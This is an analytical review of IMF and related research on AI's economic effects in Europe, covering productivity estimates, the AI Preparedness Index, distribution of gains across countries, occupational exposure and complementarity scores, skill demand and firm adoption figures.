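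Low adoption explains much more of the IMF's small estimate than the share of tasks AI can help with. Even if AI could help with every task in Europe tomorrow, the IMF's adoption rate of 18 percent and cost saving of 15 percent would produce a gain of only 2.7 percent over five years. The AI Futures Project would reply that such capable AI would save far more than 15 percent and be much easier to install, since an agent can learn a firm's systems by itself. Kapoor and colleagues would still expect firms to hesitate over who is liable for mistakes or whether anyone can check the work.

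For the years to 2030, the IMF's 1 percent productivity gain looks low but not unreasonable. It is based on cost data for a way of buying AI that most firms no longer use, but evidence still supports the assumption that Europe's firms will be slow to reorganise. In the ECB's survey at the end of 2025, two-thirds of firms said their employees used AI, but only 7 percent of firms used it significantly.

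## Which countries gain most

The IMF expects AI to raise incomes more in rich countries than in poor ones. It thinks rich countries have more work that AI can help with, are better prepared and have easier access to the technology. An accountancy firm in Luxembourg, for example, could already hand some of its work to AI, while a farming village in Cambodia has little such work and a worse internet connection. The IMF told ministers that a similar pattern was likely within Europe.

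Few economists dispute which countries will gain more from AI in the short run. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the IMF's estimate depends on a preparedness score that was never meant to be relied on so heavily.

### The AI preparedness score

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* gives 174 countries a score between 0 and 1. The score is a simple average of four parts:

- Digital infrastructure: internet connections and their cost, secure servers, online shopping and online public services.
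- Human capital and labour policies: schooling, digital skills, science graduates, retraining, social protection, and how easily wages and workers adjust.
- Innovation and economic integration: research spending, patents, credit to firms, trade barriers, and free movement of capital and people.
- Regulation and ethics: how well the law adapts to digital business, and how effective and accountable the government is.

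IMF staff first put every indicator on the same scale:

*score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)*

If internet use ranged from 10 percent of people in the least connected country to 100 percent in the most connected, a country at 82 percent would score 0.8.

Only one of the nearly thirty indicators, a count of research papers and patents, concerns AI directly. Others include landline telephones and the reliability of the post. Such indicators have some relevance, since a country with dependable parcel deliveries probably has good logistics and online shops. But together they measure general modernity more than readiness for AI. The IMF acknowledges that nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs for AI, and it advises against using the score for rankings because part of it comes from opinion surveys.

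The data are also old. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, uses scores that its authors downloaded in October 2026, which were still those for 2023. Some inputs seem to be even older. The IMF's links for several opinion surveys lead to figures from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) lists a preparedness score for every EU country. Denmark leads with 0.78, followed by the Netherlands with 0.77 and Estonia and Finland with 0.76. Germany has 0.75, France 0.70, Italy 0.62 and Poland 0.60. Bulgaria, Greece, Croatia and Romania all have 0.58, and Hungary comes last with 0.56. The best-prepared EU countries are level with the United States, which has 0.77.

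Regulation and ethics accounts for more of the gap between Denmark and Hungary than any other part. Denmark scores 0.22 out of a possible 0.25, and Hungary 0.14. This part consists of a few survey-based ratings of the legal system and the government, yet it counts for as much as the ten indicators of digital infrastructure. The IMF did not measure AI laws, so Denmark's higher score does not mean that its AI laws are better.

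### Does preparedness predict the use of AI?

The best test so far compares the score with how people use AI. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) took samples of a million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, and matched them to occupations. They estimated the hours AI saved, valued them at local wages and scaled the result up to all AI chatbots. The time saved was worth 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. Low wages alone cannot explain the difference, because they reduce GDP as well as the value of the time saved.

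Regulation and ethics predicted these savings even after Fan and Nguyen allowed for income. They left out the other three parts of the score, which follow income too closely for a regression to separate them from it. Their figures are also rough. Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and its users may not be typical. China is missing because Anthropic does not operate there.

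*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) tested the score against economic growth in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. In better-prepared countries, industries with high exposure to AI, such as finance, grew faster than industries with low exposure, such as farming. This growth gap was about two percentage points wider when preparedness was one standard deviation higher.

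AI probably did not cause finance and information services to outgrow other industries in rich, well-run countries in 2023. ChatGPT had appeared only in November 2022, and only about 8 percent of EU firms used any AI in 2023. The difference in growth could have had many other causes, including high energy prices for factories. All four parts of the score also gave similar results when the researchers tested them separately, as one would expect if each part mostly reflected how rich and well governed a country is.

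Among rich countries, the preparedness score is a poor guide to who uses AI. According to GeekWire, Stanford University's AI Index found that 64 percent of people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Norway, Ireland and France completed the top five. The United States came 24th with 28.3 percent, although its score is well above those of Ireland and France. The score is a better guide across the whole world, where use is below 10 percent in many lower-income economies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

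*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of workplaces in 35 European countries, found large national differences in AI use even among people with similar jobs in similar industries. Workers in exposed occupations were more likely to use AI in countries where digital technology and job training were widespread. This gives some support to the IMF's choice of factors, but not to its way of averaging them.

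### From scores to GDP

Cerutti and colleagues turned the preparedness score into a forecast of GDP. They divided the world into regions and calculated how much AI would raise TFP in each, starting from a benchmark country:

*TFP gain = benchmark gain × (region's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark's preparedness × exposure) × access*

Exposure here is the share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. Access is 1 if a region can freely obtain AI technology and 0.5 if restrictions halve its gains. In the main scenarios, access is 1 for every region.

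In the non-tradable sector, which includes construction, shops, schools and hospitals, the United States has a preparedness of 0.77 and an exposure of 0.67, which gives a product of 0.52. The region made up of the EU and Switzerland has 0.68 and 0.60, which gives 0.41, or 79 percent of the American figure. Low-income countries have 0.35 and 0.47, which gives 0.16, or 32 percent. If AI raises productivity in this sector by 5 percent in the United States, it therefore raises it by about 4 percent in the EU and Switzerland and by 1.6 percent in low-income countries.

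In the IMF's model of the world economy, higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms borrow and invest more. Households expect higher incomes and spend more, which pushes inflation up slightly before the extra supply brings it down. Trade spreads some of the gains to other countries. After ten years in the high-growth scenario, world TFP is 2.4 percent higher, and the additional capital brings the gain in world GDP to almost 4 percent.

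| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain after ten years, high growth | GDP gain after ten years, low growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7 percent | 1.6 percent |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4 percent | 1.5 percent |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2 percent | 1.1 percent |
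| Emerging Asia, including Russia | 0.50 | 3.0 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Rest of the world | 0.35 (assumed) | 2.2 percent | 0.7 percent |

The Dublin paper mentions only the high-growth scenario. In the low-growth scenario, world GDP rises by 1.3 percent. Cerutti and colleagues based the two scenarios on a low and a high figure from earlier simulations of the British economy, which they adjusted to get American TFP gains of 1.5 and 4.3 percent over ten years.

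The Dublin paper also repeats the researchers' conclusion that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries. In the researchers' own results, only the United States reaches double the low-income gain. Europe's gain is about 1.6 times that of the low-income group, so "more than double" was the wrong figure for European ministers. The ratio exceeds two only if one includes the rest of the world, a leftover group to which the researchers assigned the low-income scores.

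#### Where the gap comes from

Unprepared countries gain less in the model because Cerutti and colleagues assumed they would, multiplying the benchmark gain by a preparedness score. They had no data showing that productivity gains are proportional to that score.

The multiplication is also questionable because the score has no natural zero. Zero marks the worst country on each indicator, so a country scoring 0.70 is not twice as prepared as one scoring 0.35. If the IMF had added 0.2 to every score, the ranking would be the same, but low-income countries would have 57 percent of American preparedness instead of 45 percent, and their productivity gain would be a quarter larger.

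Counting jobs may also understate what AI can do for factories. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that AI might improve robots and machines more than their measure suggests. They make the point about China, but it applies equally to Czechia and Slovakia, where manufacturing is a large part of the economy.

The paper tests two variations on the high-growth scenario. In one, restrictions on technology halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. Those countries lost about one percentage point of GDP, leaving the American gain more than three times that of low-income countries. In the other, poorer countries raised their preparedness to the level of the best in their group, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Both results follow fairly directly from the formula.

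The simulation cannot show which European countries gain most, because it treats the EU and Switzerland as a single economy. The Dublin paper says the same pattern is likely across Europe and offers a chart of preparedness scores as evidence. The simulation behind the 1 percent estimate is better evidence, because it shows Luxembourg gaining more than Romania.

### Gains and losses through trade

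A country can also gain from AI that its trading partners use. Muhammed Yıldırım, an economist at Harvard and Koç University, used a model of world trade to estimate this gain in *AI and Trade*, an article based on joint work with OECD economists. He calculated the productivity gain in each industry using its exposure to AI, the pace of adoption and the results of experiments. In his medium scenario, AI is assumed to spread like computers and the internet, and in his slow one, like electricity.

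AI use abroad affects a country in two ways. First, imports become cheaper, whether or not the country uses AI itself. If German steelmakers become more productive, Slovak carmakers pay less for steel and German drivers pay less for Slovak cars. Second, foreign competitors can charge less. A Slovak engineering consultancy that ignores AI could lose customers to an Irish one that uses it. In the model, this second effect is negative for any country that adopts AI more slowly than the world average.

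The resulting order of EU countries differs considerably from the order of preparedness scores:

| Country | Preparedness score | EU rank by preparedness | EU rank in the trade model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.69 | 10 | 1 |
| Sweden | 0.75 | 5 (tied) | 2 |
| Belgium | 0.67 | 11 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | 2 | 4 |
| Denmark | 0.78 | 1 | 7 |
| Germany | 0.75 | 5 (tied) | 8 |
| France | 0.70 | 9 | 12 |
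| Estonia | 0.76 | 3 (tied) | 13 |
| Italy | 0.62 | 20 | 18 |
| Hungary | 0.56 | 27 | 19 |
| Romania | 0.58 | 23 (tied) | 25 |
| Cyprus | 0.63 | 17 (tied) | 27 |

Ireland gains the most, ahead of the United States, because it trades so much and specialises in services that AI can improve. It gains almost as much from foreign AI as from its own. France, which has a larger and more self-sufficient economy, gains little from AI abroad. Romania, Bulgaria and Croatia rank near the bottom under both approaches, so that finding is fairly reliable, but the rankings in the middle depend much more on the method.

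Yıldırim also considered what would happen if the EU adopted AI slowly or not at all while the rest of the world adopted it at the medium pace. The EU's share of world income would fall by 2.5 to 4.1 percent. He calls this striking, but the percentages are of the EU's share, not of world income. If that share is about 18 percent, the loss is between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points, and the upper figure assumes that Europe uses no AI for ten years.

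Europe may not be behind. Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce point out in Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* that a larger share of working-age adults use generative AI in the EU than in the United States. But trade depends more on what firms do with AI than on how many people have tried it, and Europe has often been slower than the United States to adopt business technology.

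### Could cheap AI help poorer countries catch up?

In April 2026, the IMF published *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that looked further ahead. About 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed two possible futures in which AI can do a wide range of mental and physical work by the early 2030s. AI spreads slowly and unevenly in one and very quickly in the other. The participants expected the gap between countries to widen in both.

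They also raised a danger that the IMF's simulation leaves out. Poor countries have often grown by making goods cheaply for rich ones. If robots reduce the cost of labour, factories could move back to rich countries, and poor countries would lose this way to grow. However, these are a workshop's judgements, and the note illustrates them with GDP estimates from Cerutti and colleagues, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

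One argument that poorer countries could catch up is that AI is getting cheaper. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent. Cerutti and colleagues mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced model relatively cheaply, and M-Pesa, which let Kenyans bank by mobile phone without waiting for bank branches. AI might likewise give a small Romanian town legal or engineering advice that it could not afford before.

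Cheaper AI also weakens one of the IMF's reasons for expecting eastern Europe to lag, which is that low wages hold back adoption. Suppose an AI subscription costs €25 a month. An employer who pays €40 an hour recovers the cost after less than 40 minutes of saved work, and one who pays €10 an hour does so after two and a half hours. If users save three hours a week, as euro area workers report, both employers recover the cost within a week. Low wages are therefore no longer much of an obstacle to simple uses of AI, though they still matter for expensive projects, such as rebuilding a company's records around AI.

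Gambacorta and colleagues cite research showing that newer technologies reach poor countries sooner than older ones did. But Comin and Mestieri, who wrote one of the cited studies, also found that poor countries used those technologies less intensively than rich countries did. The same could happen with AI if people everywhere have chatbots but only some countries reorganise work around them.

Fan and Nguyen found signs of both. In Tanzania, nearly all the time AI saves goes to professionals, who make up less than 5 percent of workers. In the United States, the savings are spread more broadly. But between November 2025 and February 2026, AI use became less concentrated in high-paid occupations in 53 of 110 countries, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. Concentration tended to fall where English is an official language. Three months is a short period, and some of the change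 may reflect a wider range of people signing up for Claude.

Pierre Mandon, an economist at the World Bank, argues that governments can improve their countries' chances of gaining from AI. In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, he identifies 24 countries, including Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Rwanda, whose preparedness scores are higher than the sophistication of their exports and research would predict. He attributes this to deliberate policy, above all in regulation. Policy may well explain part of the difference, but so might other factors the comparison leaves out, and a high score does not guarantee that people use AI.

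Catching up therefore looks more plausible inside Europe than worldwide. Romania and Bulgaria have good internet connections, educated workers and access to the same AI products as Denmark. They seem to lack training and the large service industries in which AI is most useful, but governments can provide at least the training fairly quickly. In many low-income countries, by contrast, most people do work that a chatbot can barely help with, however cheap it is.

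### From uneven gains to unrest

The Dublin paper twice links uneven gains to social unrest or conflict without citing a source either time. Cerutti and colleagues did not study conflict, and they left out inequality within countries.

Every region becomes richer in both of the paper's scenarios, and the results do not point to conflict between countries. In the high-growth scenario, the EU and Switzerland gain 1.7 percentage points more than low-income countries over ten years, or less than 0.2 points a year. By comparison, Poland has typically grown at least two points a year faster than Germany since joining the EU in 2004. A difference of 0.2 points could slow that kind of catching up but would be far too small to reverse it.

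Unrest within countries is easier to imagine, because people notice losing a job more than they notice slightly lower growth. The workshop participants thought political resistance might be stronger in advanced economies, where more workers are exposed to AI. If they are right, unrest is as likely in the countries that gain most from AI as in those that gain least. They also feared that competition for energy and raw materials could raise tensions between countries, a risk that depends little on how evenly the gains are shared.

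## Measuring which jobs AI could change

The fear of unrest in rich countries starts from the share of workers exposed to AI. The IMF estimates this at about 60 percent in advanced Europe, compared with 45 percent in emerging Europe and 40 percent worldwide. These percentages come from a ranking of occupations by how much their work overlaps with AI. The ranking does not measure how many jobs AI could do, and the IMF economists who adapted it warned against using it for a headline figure.

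Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* and applied it to six countries. Three months later, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) extended it in *Gen-AI* to more than 120 countries. The Dublin paper regroups their results for Europe.

### Scoring a judge and a clerk

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the exposure score in 2021, before either study and before ChatGPT. They took ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech and inductive reasoning, then used crowdsourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. Understanding speech, for instance, scores 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's AI score is the sum of its ten ratings.

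An occupation's exposure is the average AI score of the abilities it requires, with more weight on those that matter most in the job:

*exposure = sum of (AI score × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)*

Prevalence is how common an ability is in the occupation, and importance is how crucial it is. Both come from O*NET, a US government database of nearly 1,000 occupations. Suppose a job needed only two abilities: understanding speech, with an AI score of 6, and lifting, with a score of 2. If speech had three times the weight of lifting, as it might for a receptionist, exposure would be 5. If the weights were reversed, as they might be for a furniture mover, exposure would be 3.

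A judge and a court clerk both read, listen and write for most of the day, so both have high exposure. But few people would accept a verdict from a machine, while hardly anyone minds if software files the documents. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore added a complementarity score, which averages six features of a job:

- Communication: talking face to face and speaking in public.
- Responsibility: for results and for other people's health and safety.
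- Physical conditions: working outdoors or physically close to others.
- Criticality: how serious mistakes are, and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions.
- Routine: how unstructured the work is and how little of it machines already do.
- Skills: how much education and training the job requires.

The result runs from 0.31 for people who cut and trim materials by hand to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58. It then reduces the exposure score:

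*adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (complementarity − 0.31))*

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge and the clerk both have an exposure of 0.9, but complementarity is 0.70 for the judge and 0.45 for the clerk. The judge's adjusted exposure is 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55. The clerk's is 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77. The clerk looks much more replaceable, even though AI overlaps equally with both jobs.

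The economists chose the features by judgement, using 11 of the 57 working conditions in O*NET plus its training levels. Leaving out any one of the six features made little difference to the results. But weighting them equally has some odd effects. For example, working outdoors raises a job's score, which is reasonable for a firefighter but is little help in judging whether software could replace an accountant.

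### How the ranking becomes 60 percent

Cazzaniga and colleagues based the 60 percent figure on two cut-offs, not on the adjusted score. They called an occupation highly exposed if its exposure was above that of the median occupation, and highly complementary if its complementarity was above the median. They then used employment statistics from the International Labour Organization to find how many people work in each kind of occupation.

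About half of all occupations are highly exposed by definition, but the share of workers in them varies by country. It is higher in advanced economies, which employ many managers, professionals and clerks, than in India, where many people are farm workers or labourers and only 26 percent of workers are in highly exposed occupations.

| Country group | Highly exposed | Of which high complementarity | Of which low complementarity |
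|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 percent of workers | 27 percent | 33 percent |
| Emerging markets | 40 percent | 16 percent | 24 percent |
| Low-income countries | 26 percent | 8 percent | 18 percent |

About 60 percent of workers in advanced Europe are in exposed jobs, and about half of those jobs have high complementarity. That leaves roughly 30 percent of all workers in exposed jobs where replacement is more likely, a figure that headlines about the 60 percent usually omit. This share ranges from 26 to 46 percent across individual advanced economies.

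If exposed jobs in emerging Europe divide as they do in emerging markets generally, about 60 percent of them have low complementarity, and those jobs employ 27 percent of the region's workers. The gap between Western and emerging Europe in the share of workers in such jobs is then about 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for all exposed jobs. Most of Western Europe's additional exposure would therefore be in jobs that AI is more likely to assist.

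#### Moving the cut-off

The median is an arbitrary cut-off, and a stricter one would produce a much smaller headline figure. In Britain, almost 70 percent of workers are in the more exposed half of occupations, but only 40 percent are in the top fifth. In the United States, the share falls from 60 percent to almost 30 percent. Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the exposure score was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers. Cazzaniga and colleagues repeated that the scores only compare occupations with one another, but also published the headline figure.

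The score ranks occupations against each other, so the 60 percent figure would not change if AI became twice as good at everything. Every occupation would keep its rank, and the same half would be above the median.

Ireland's Department of Finance used the same method in a May presentation, *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland* (Hrynczuk, 2026), which reports that 63 percent of Irish employment is "relatively exposed" to AI. That wording is more accurate than the Dublin paper's "highly exposed".

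The 60 percent is a share of workers, whereas the IMF's productivity estimate implies that AI could help with about 38 percent of European tasks. A worker in a highly exposed occupation counts in full towards the 60 percent, even if AI could help with only some of the job.

#### Why this is not a forecast of job losses

Neither the 60 percent nor the 30 percent is a forecast of job losses. Cazzaniga and colleagues assume that the tasks in each occupation and the size of each industry stay the same, and they leave out what AI costs, how fast firms adopt it and which new jobs it creates. A clerk in a highly exposed job might work for an employer who never buys the software, or might move to a new task in the same office.

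AI could also hurt workers in jobs with high complementarity. Those who cannot use it may lose out to colleagues who can. If AI lets lawyers handle twice as many cases, a country might need fewer lawyers, unless lower fees bring in enough new clients.

### Who has the exposed jobs

The Dublin paper's statements about women, graduates and older workers rest on much narrower evidence than the 60 percent figure. To find out who does which job, the IMF needed detailed surveys of individual workers, and it used ones from Britain, the United States, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. The patterns are similar in most of these countries, which makes them more credible, but none of the six is in the EU.

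In the United States, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men work in highly exposed occupations. Men do more of the manual work that has little overlap with AI. Women have more of the clerical jobs, where complementarity is low, and more of the professional jobs, where it is high, so the IMF expects them to face both more risk and more opportunity. However, the risk and the opportunity will often fall to different women, such as a secretary who loses her job and a doctor whom AI makes more productive.

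Graduates are also more exposed. In Britain, 36 percent of them work in exposed jobs with low complementarity, compared with 26 percent of workers with the least schooling. By this measure, graduates face a slightly higher risk of replacement. But more than half of British graduates work in exposed jobs with high complementarity, compared with 17 percent of workers with the least schooling.

Graduates have also found it easier to move to safer work. Cazzaniga and colleagues followed workers in Britain and Brazil for up to five quarters. When graduates left exposed, low-complementarity occupations, more than a third moved to high-complementarity ones. These moves typically happened in their twenties and thirties and were associated with higher pay. Workers without degrees made such moves less often.

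Those moves took place when employers still needed plenty of clerks and junior staff. If AI eliminated many such jobs at once, far more people would compete for the same senior positions. Young graduates would also lose some of the jobs in which they used to gain experience. But AI might help them learn faster. Cazzaniga and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant helped the least experienced workers most.

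Older workers are not consistently more or less exposed to AI than others, but those who lose a job have more trouble finding another. In both Britain and Brazil, people aged 55 and over were less likely than younger workers to have a new job a year later. Possible reasons include outdated skills, reluctance to move house, and employers who see little point in training someone close to retirement.

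### What exposure could mean for incomes

Earlier automation mainly threatened people in the middle of the pay scale. AI-exposed jobs with low complementarity are spread fairly evenly across the scale, while those with high complementarity are concentrated near the top. This could widen the gap between high and low earners, but it might not, because high earners also have more work that AI could take over.

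Cazzaniga and colleagues explored this with a model of the British economy. They assumed that AI would reduce labour's share of national income by 5.5 percentage points, as happened in Britain between 1980 and 2014, and then compared three scenarios:

- If AI does little to increase demand for high-complementarity work, inequality in pay falls, because high earners lose more of their tasks.
- If AI strongly increases that demand, inequality in pay rises. Total income falls by 2 percent for low-income workers and grows by almost 8 percent at the top.
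- If AI also makes workers much more productive, everyone gains, from 2 percent at the bottom to almost 14 percent at the top.

Wealth becomes more unequal in all three scenarios, because AI raises the return on capital and the rich own most of it.

Whether low-paid workers lose 2 percent or gain 2 percent depends on the productivity boost. In the third scenario, total factor productivity rises by almost 4 percent, mostly within ten years, which is about twice the annual pace the IMF now expects in Europe. If Europe gets only the smaller gain, low-paid workers could plausibly end up worse off even though the economy grows.

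### New skills in job advertisements

Exposure scores describe jobs as they were when the scores were made. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, looked at how employers' demands are changing. They mainly used millions of online job advertisements from Brazil, Britain, Denmark, Germany, South Africa and the United States, collected by the data company Lightcast.

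The researchers count a skill as new if fewer than 1 percent of the American job advertisements from 2010 to 2024 that mention it date from 2010 or 2011. About one job advertisement in ten in the advanced economies asks for at least one new skill, compared with about one in twenty in Brazil and South Africa. More than half of the new skills concern information technology.

AI skills appeared in fewer than 1 percent of American job advertisements before 2015 and in almost 5 percent by 2025. In 2024, about half of the advertisements that mentioned these skills asked only for the ability to use AI, a quarter only for the ability to develop it, and a quarter for both.

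The definition also covers many skills unrelated to AI. In Germany, the ten new skills with the largest increase in demand in 2024 included milling cutters and industrial dishwashers as well as generative AI. Online advertisements also overrepresent professional jobs and miss skills that firms teach their existing staff.

#### Two skill indices

The Dublin paper uses this research to compare European countries on two indices, one of skill imbalance and one of skill readiness. The IMF treats the readiness index as a measure of "AI readiness in terms of skills", but both indices cover all new skills, not just those related to AI.

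The Skill Imbalance Index compares demand with supply. For demand, Jaumotte and colleagues took each country's mix of occupations and assumed that every occupation needs new skills as often as it does in the United States. For supply, they took recent graduates by subject and assumed that they have new skills as often as American graduates do. They then expressed both as ratios to the American level and calculated:

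*imbalance = (relative demand − relative supply) ÷ largest difference in any country*

The last step puts the results on a scale from −1 to 1. Luxembourg, Sweden and the Netherlands have high demand relative to supply, while Ireland and Poland have the reverse. Luxembourg's apparent shortage is partly a result of the method, because the country has few graduates of its own but already hires many foreign-born workers.

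The Skill Readiness Index averages four measures: graduates with new IT skills, graduates with other new skills, adults' basic skills such as literacy and numeracy, and how many adults take part in job-related training. Ireland, Finland and Denmark lead, and Italy and Hungary come last among the EU countries covered. This index is more useful because its last two measures come from each country's own adults.

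The imbalance index is a weak basis for policy. It implies that Ireland should encourage its firms to make more use of new skills, but Hrynczuk reports that 11 percent of Irish job advertisements mentioned AI in November 2025, which does not suggest a lack of interest. The two measures differ, since a country's employers could want AI skills but few other new ones. Still, the advertisements are better evidence of what Irish employers want than the American habits that the index assumes.

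#### Entry-level jobs and the 3.6 percent

New skills in general seem to benefit workers. In Britain and the United States, job advertisements that ask for a new skill offer about 3 percent more pay than very similar ones that don't. American areas where demand for new skills grew faster also gained more jobs.

AI skills are an exception because they come with higher advertised pay but have not increased overall employment in the areas where demand for them grew. In exposed occupations with low complementarity, employment after five years was 3.6 percent lower in areas with more demand for AI skills than in other areas. Jaumotte and colleagues got this figure by multiplying the 6.3 percent lower employment associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the share of advertisements asking for AI skills by the actual rise of 0.57 points.

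The 3.6 percent is a difference between American regions, so it does not mean that these occupations shrank by that much. It is also weak evidence about chatbots. The study appeared in January 2026, so in any area with five years of results, AI skills must have arrived by about 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Employment was also temporarily lower in occupations with little exposure. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that job losses in exposed occupations may have reduced spending on other local services. These areas may also have differed in ways unrelated to AI.

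Young people are more likely than older workers to be in exposed jobs with low complementarity, especially if they have degrees. Jaumotte and colleagues rely on other American studies for evidence that this is already affecting young people. Those studies found less entry-level hiring in jobs where AI can take over tasks. Their own employment estimates are by occupation and do not look at young workers separately. The Dublin paper's warning about entry-level jobs is therefore a reasonable inference from American evidence, not a finding about Europe.

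### Testing the scores

If the complementarity score is valid, AI should affect judges and clerks differently, and some evidence suggests that it does. Jaumotte and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2023, American areas where more firms had adopted AI saw weaker growth in job advertisements for low-complementarity occupations than for high-complementarity ones. The difference was 2.5 percent for a typical difference in adoption between areas. This supports the score's prediction that low-complementarity occupations fare worse, although the adoption data predate generative AI.

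Averages for large occupational groups can hide jobs at risk. Software developers belong to the professionals, a group with high complementarity on average, but their share of American job advertisements fell between 2021 and 2024. Jaumotte and colleagues link this fall to AI tools that increasingly automate developers' work. AI may be only part of the explanation, because technology companies had also hired unusually many people during the pandemic.

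The 60 percent figure depends heavily on such averages. The IMF could mostly distinguish more than 400 occupations in the six countries with detailed surveys, but it had only 72 broad groups for its worldwide comparison. In the international classification of occupations, judges are in the same broad group as librarians, journalists and actors.

#### The same job in different countries

The method also assumes that people with the same occupation do the same work everywhere. A bookkeeper who keeps paper ledgers gets the same score as one who works entirely on a computer. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), a working paper from the Polish research institute IBS, tested this assumption with data on workers' actual tasks. Exposure was far lower in low-income countries than in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupations did different work. Another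 version of the paper, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (2025), attributes about 47 percent of the variation between countries to such differences, which arise mainly from how much people use computers.

The 45 percent figure for emerging Europe may therefore be somewhat too high compared with the 60 percent for advanced Europe. The error is probably smaller than in the poorest countries, because offices in Bucharest and Berlin use much the same software. The IBS researchers also found that exposure had risen in high-income countries over the past decade, mostly because tasks changed within occupations, which a fixed score for each occupation would miss.

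#### AI that acts on its own

Felten and his co-authors scored "narrow" AI, which finds patterns and makes predictions. Their measure covers text and image generators, but it was not designed to cover AI combined with robots or software that thinks and acts autonomously, such as AI agents.

Agents could also weaken the protection that complementarity is supposed to give. A judge's complementarity is high partly because society wants a person to be responsible for the decision, and society could change its mind. Pizzinelli and colleagues anticipated this by adding a weight to their formula:

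*adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − weight × (complementarity − 0.31))*

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 removes the protection. At a weight of 0.5, the judge's score in the earlier example rises from 0.55 to 0.72 and the clerk's from 0.77 to 0.84, which nearly halves the gap between them. Nobody knows the right weight, and it probably differs by profession, since people may trust AI to handle tax returns long before they trust it to decide prison sentences.

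#### Exposure compared with actual use

Records of how people use AI avoid some of these problems, because they show what AI does now and can measure it in hours instead of ranks. Fan and Nguyen's study of conversations with Claude uses such records. It found that AI in Tanzania saves time almost only for professionals, which is consistent with the IMF's scores.

The two approaches produce very different gaps between countries. The IMF's scores put the share of exposed workers in advanced economies at 1.5 times that in emerging markets and 2.3 times that in low-income countries. Fan and Nguyen's estimated time savings, as a share of GDP, are 7 times as large in high-income countries as in middle-income ones and about 40 times as large as in low-income ones. The country groups are not identical and the time savings are rough estimates, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to measurement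 alone.

An occupation score also cannot explain why people with similar jobs use AI more in some countries than in others, as the study of European workplaces found. A payroll clerk in Denmark and one in Romania would get the same exposure score, even if only the Danish clerk's employer had bought AI software.

Usage records have the opposite weakness, because they cover only what people have already chosen to do with AI. Chatbot conversations also provide little information about AI systems that companies run without staff involvement. A job may have no recorded AI use because AI cannot help with it or because nobody has tried. The IMF's ranking is still a sensible starting point for ministers who want to know which workers might need help in five years, especially the 30 percent in exposed jobs with low complementarity. It is not suited to judging how many of those workers AI has affected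 so far.

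## What firms, workers and trials show so far

ChatGPT had been available for almost four years when the ministers met in Dublin, so researchers could compare some projections with results. European firms have adopted AI quickly, but few use it extensively. In trials, workers with AI usually get more done. In software, where researchers can trace the gain through to the finished product, most of it is lost before that stage. Few employers report cutting jobs because of AI, although young people in some exposed industries have fared worse.

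### How many firms use AI

The official figures come from a Eurostat survey of 157,000 enterprises with at least ten employees. The share of EU firms using at least one kind of AI rose only slightly, from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 8.1 percent in 2023. It then rose to 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI*. Some of the 2025 increase may come from a change in the questionnaire. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that Eurostat added an eighth kind of AI to its list that year.

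Denmark has the highest share of firms using AI, at 42 percent, followed by Finland at 37.8 and Sweden at 35, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Romania has the lowest, at 5.2 percent, followed by Poland and Bulgaria at about 8.5. The shares for Bulgaria and the EU as a whole both more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but the gap between them grew from about 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points. Cheap AI had not helped eastern Europe catch up by 2025, though it may yet do so.

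The European Central Bank's own survey gives a much higher figure. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, report that about 70 percent of some 6,000 firms in 12 countries used AI in December 2025. In the Netherlands, more than 80 percent of firms use AI according to the ECB, but only about 23 percent do according to Eurostat.

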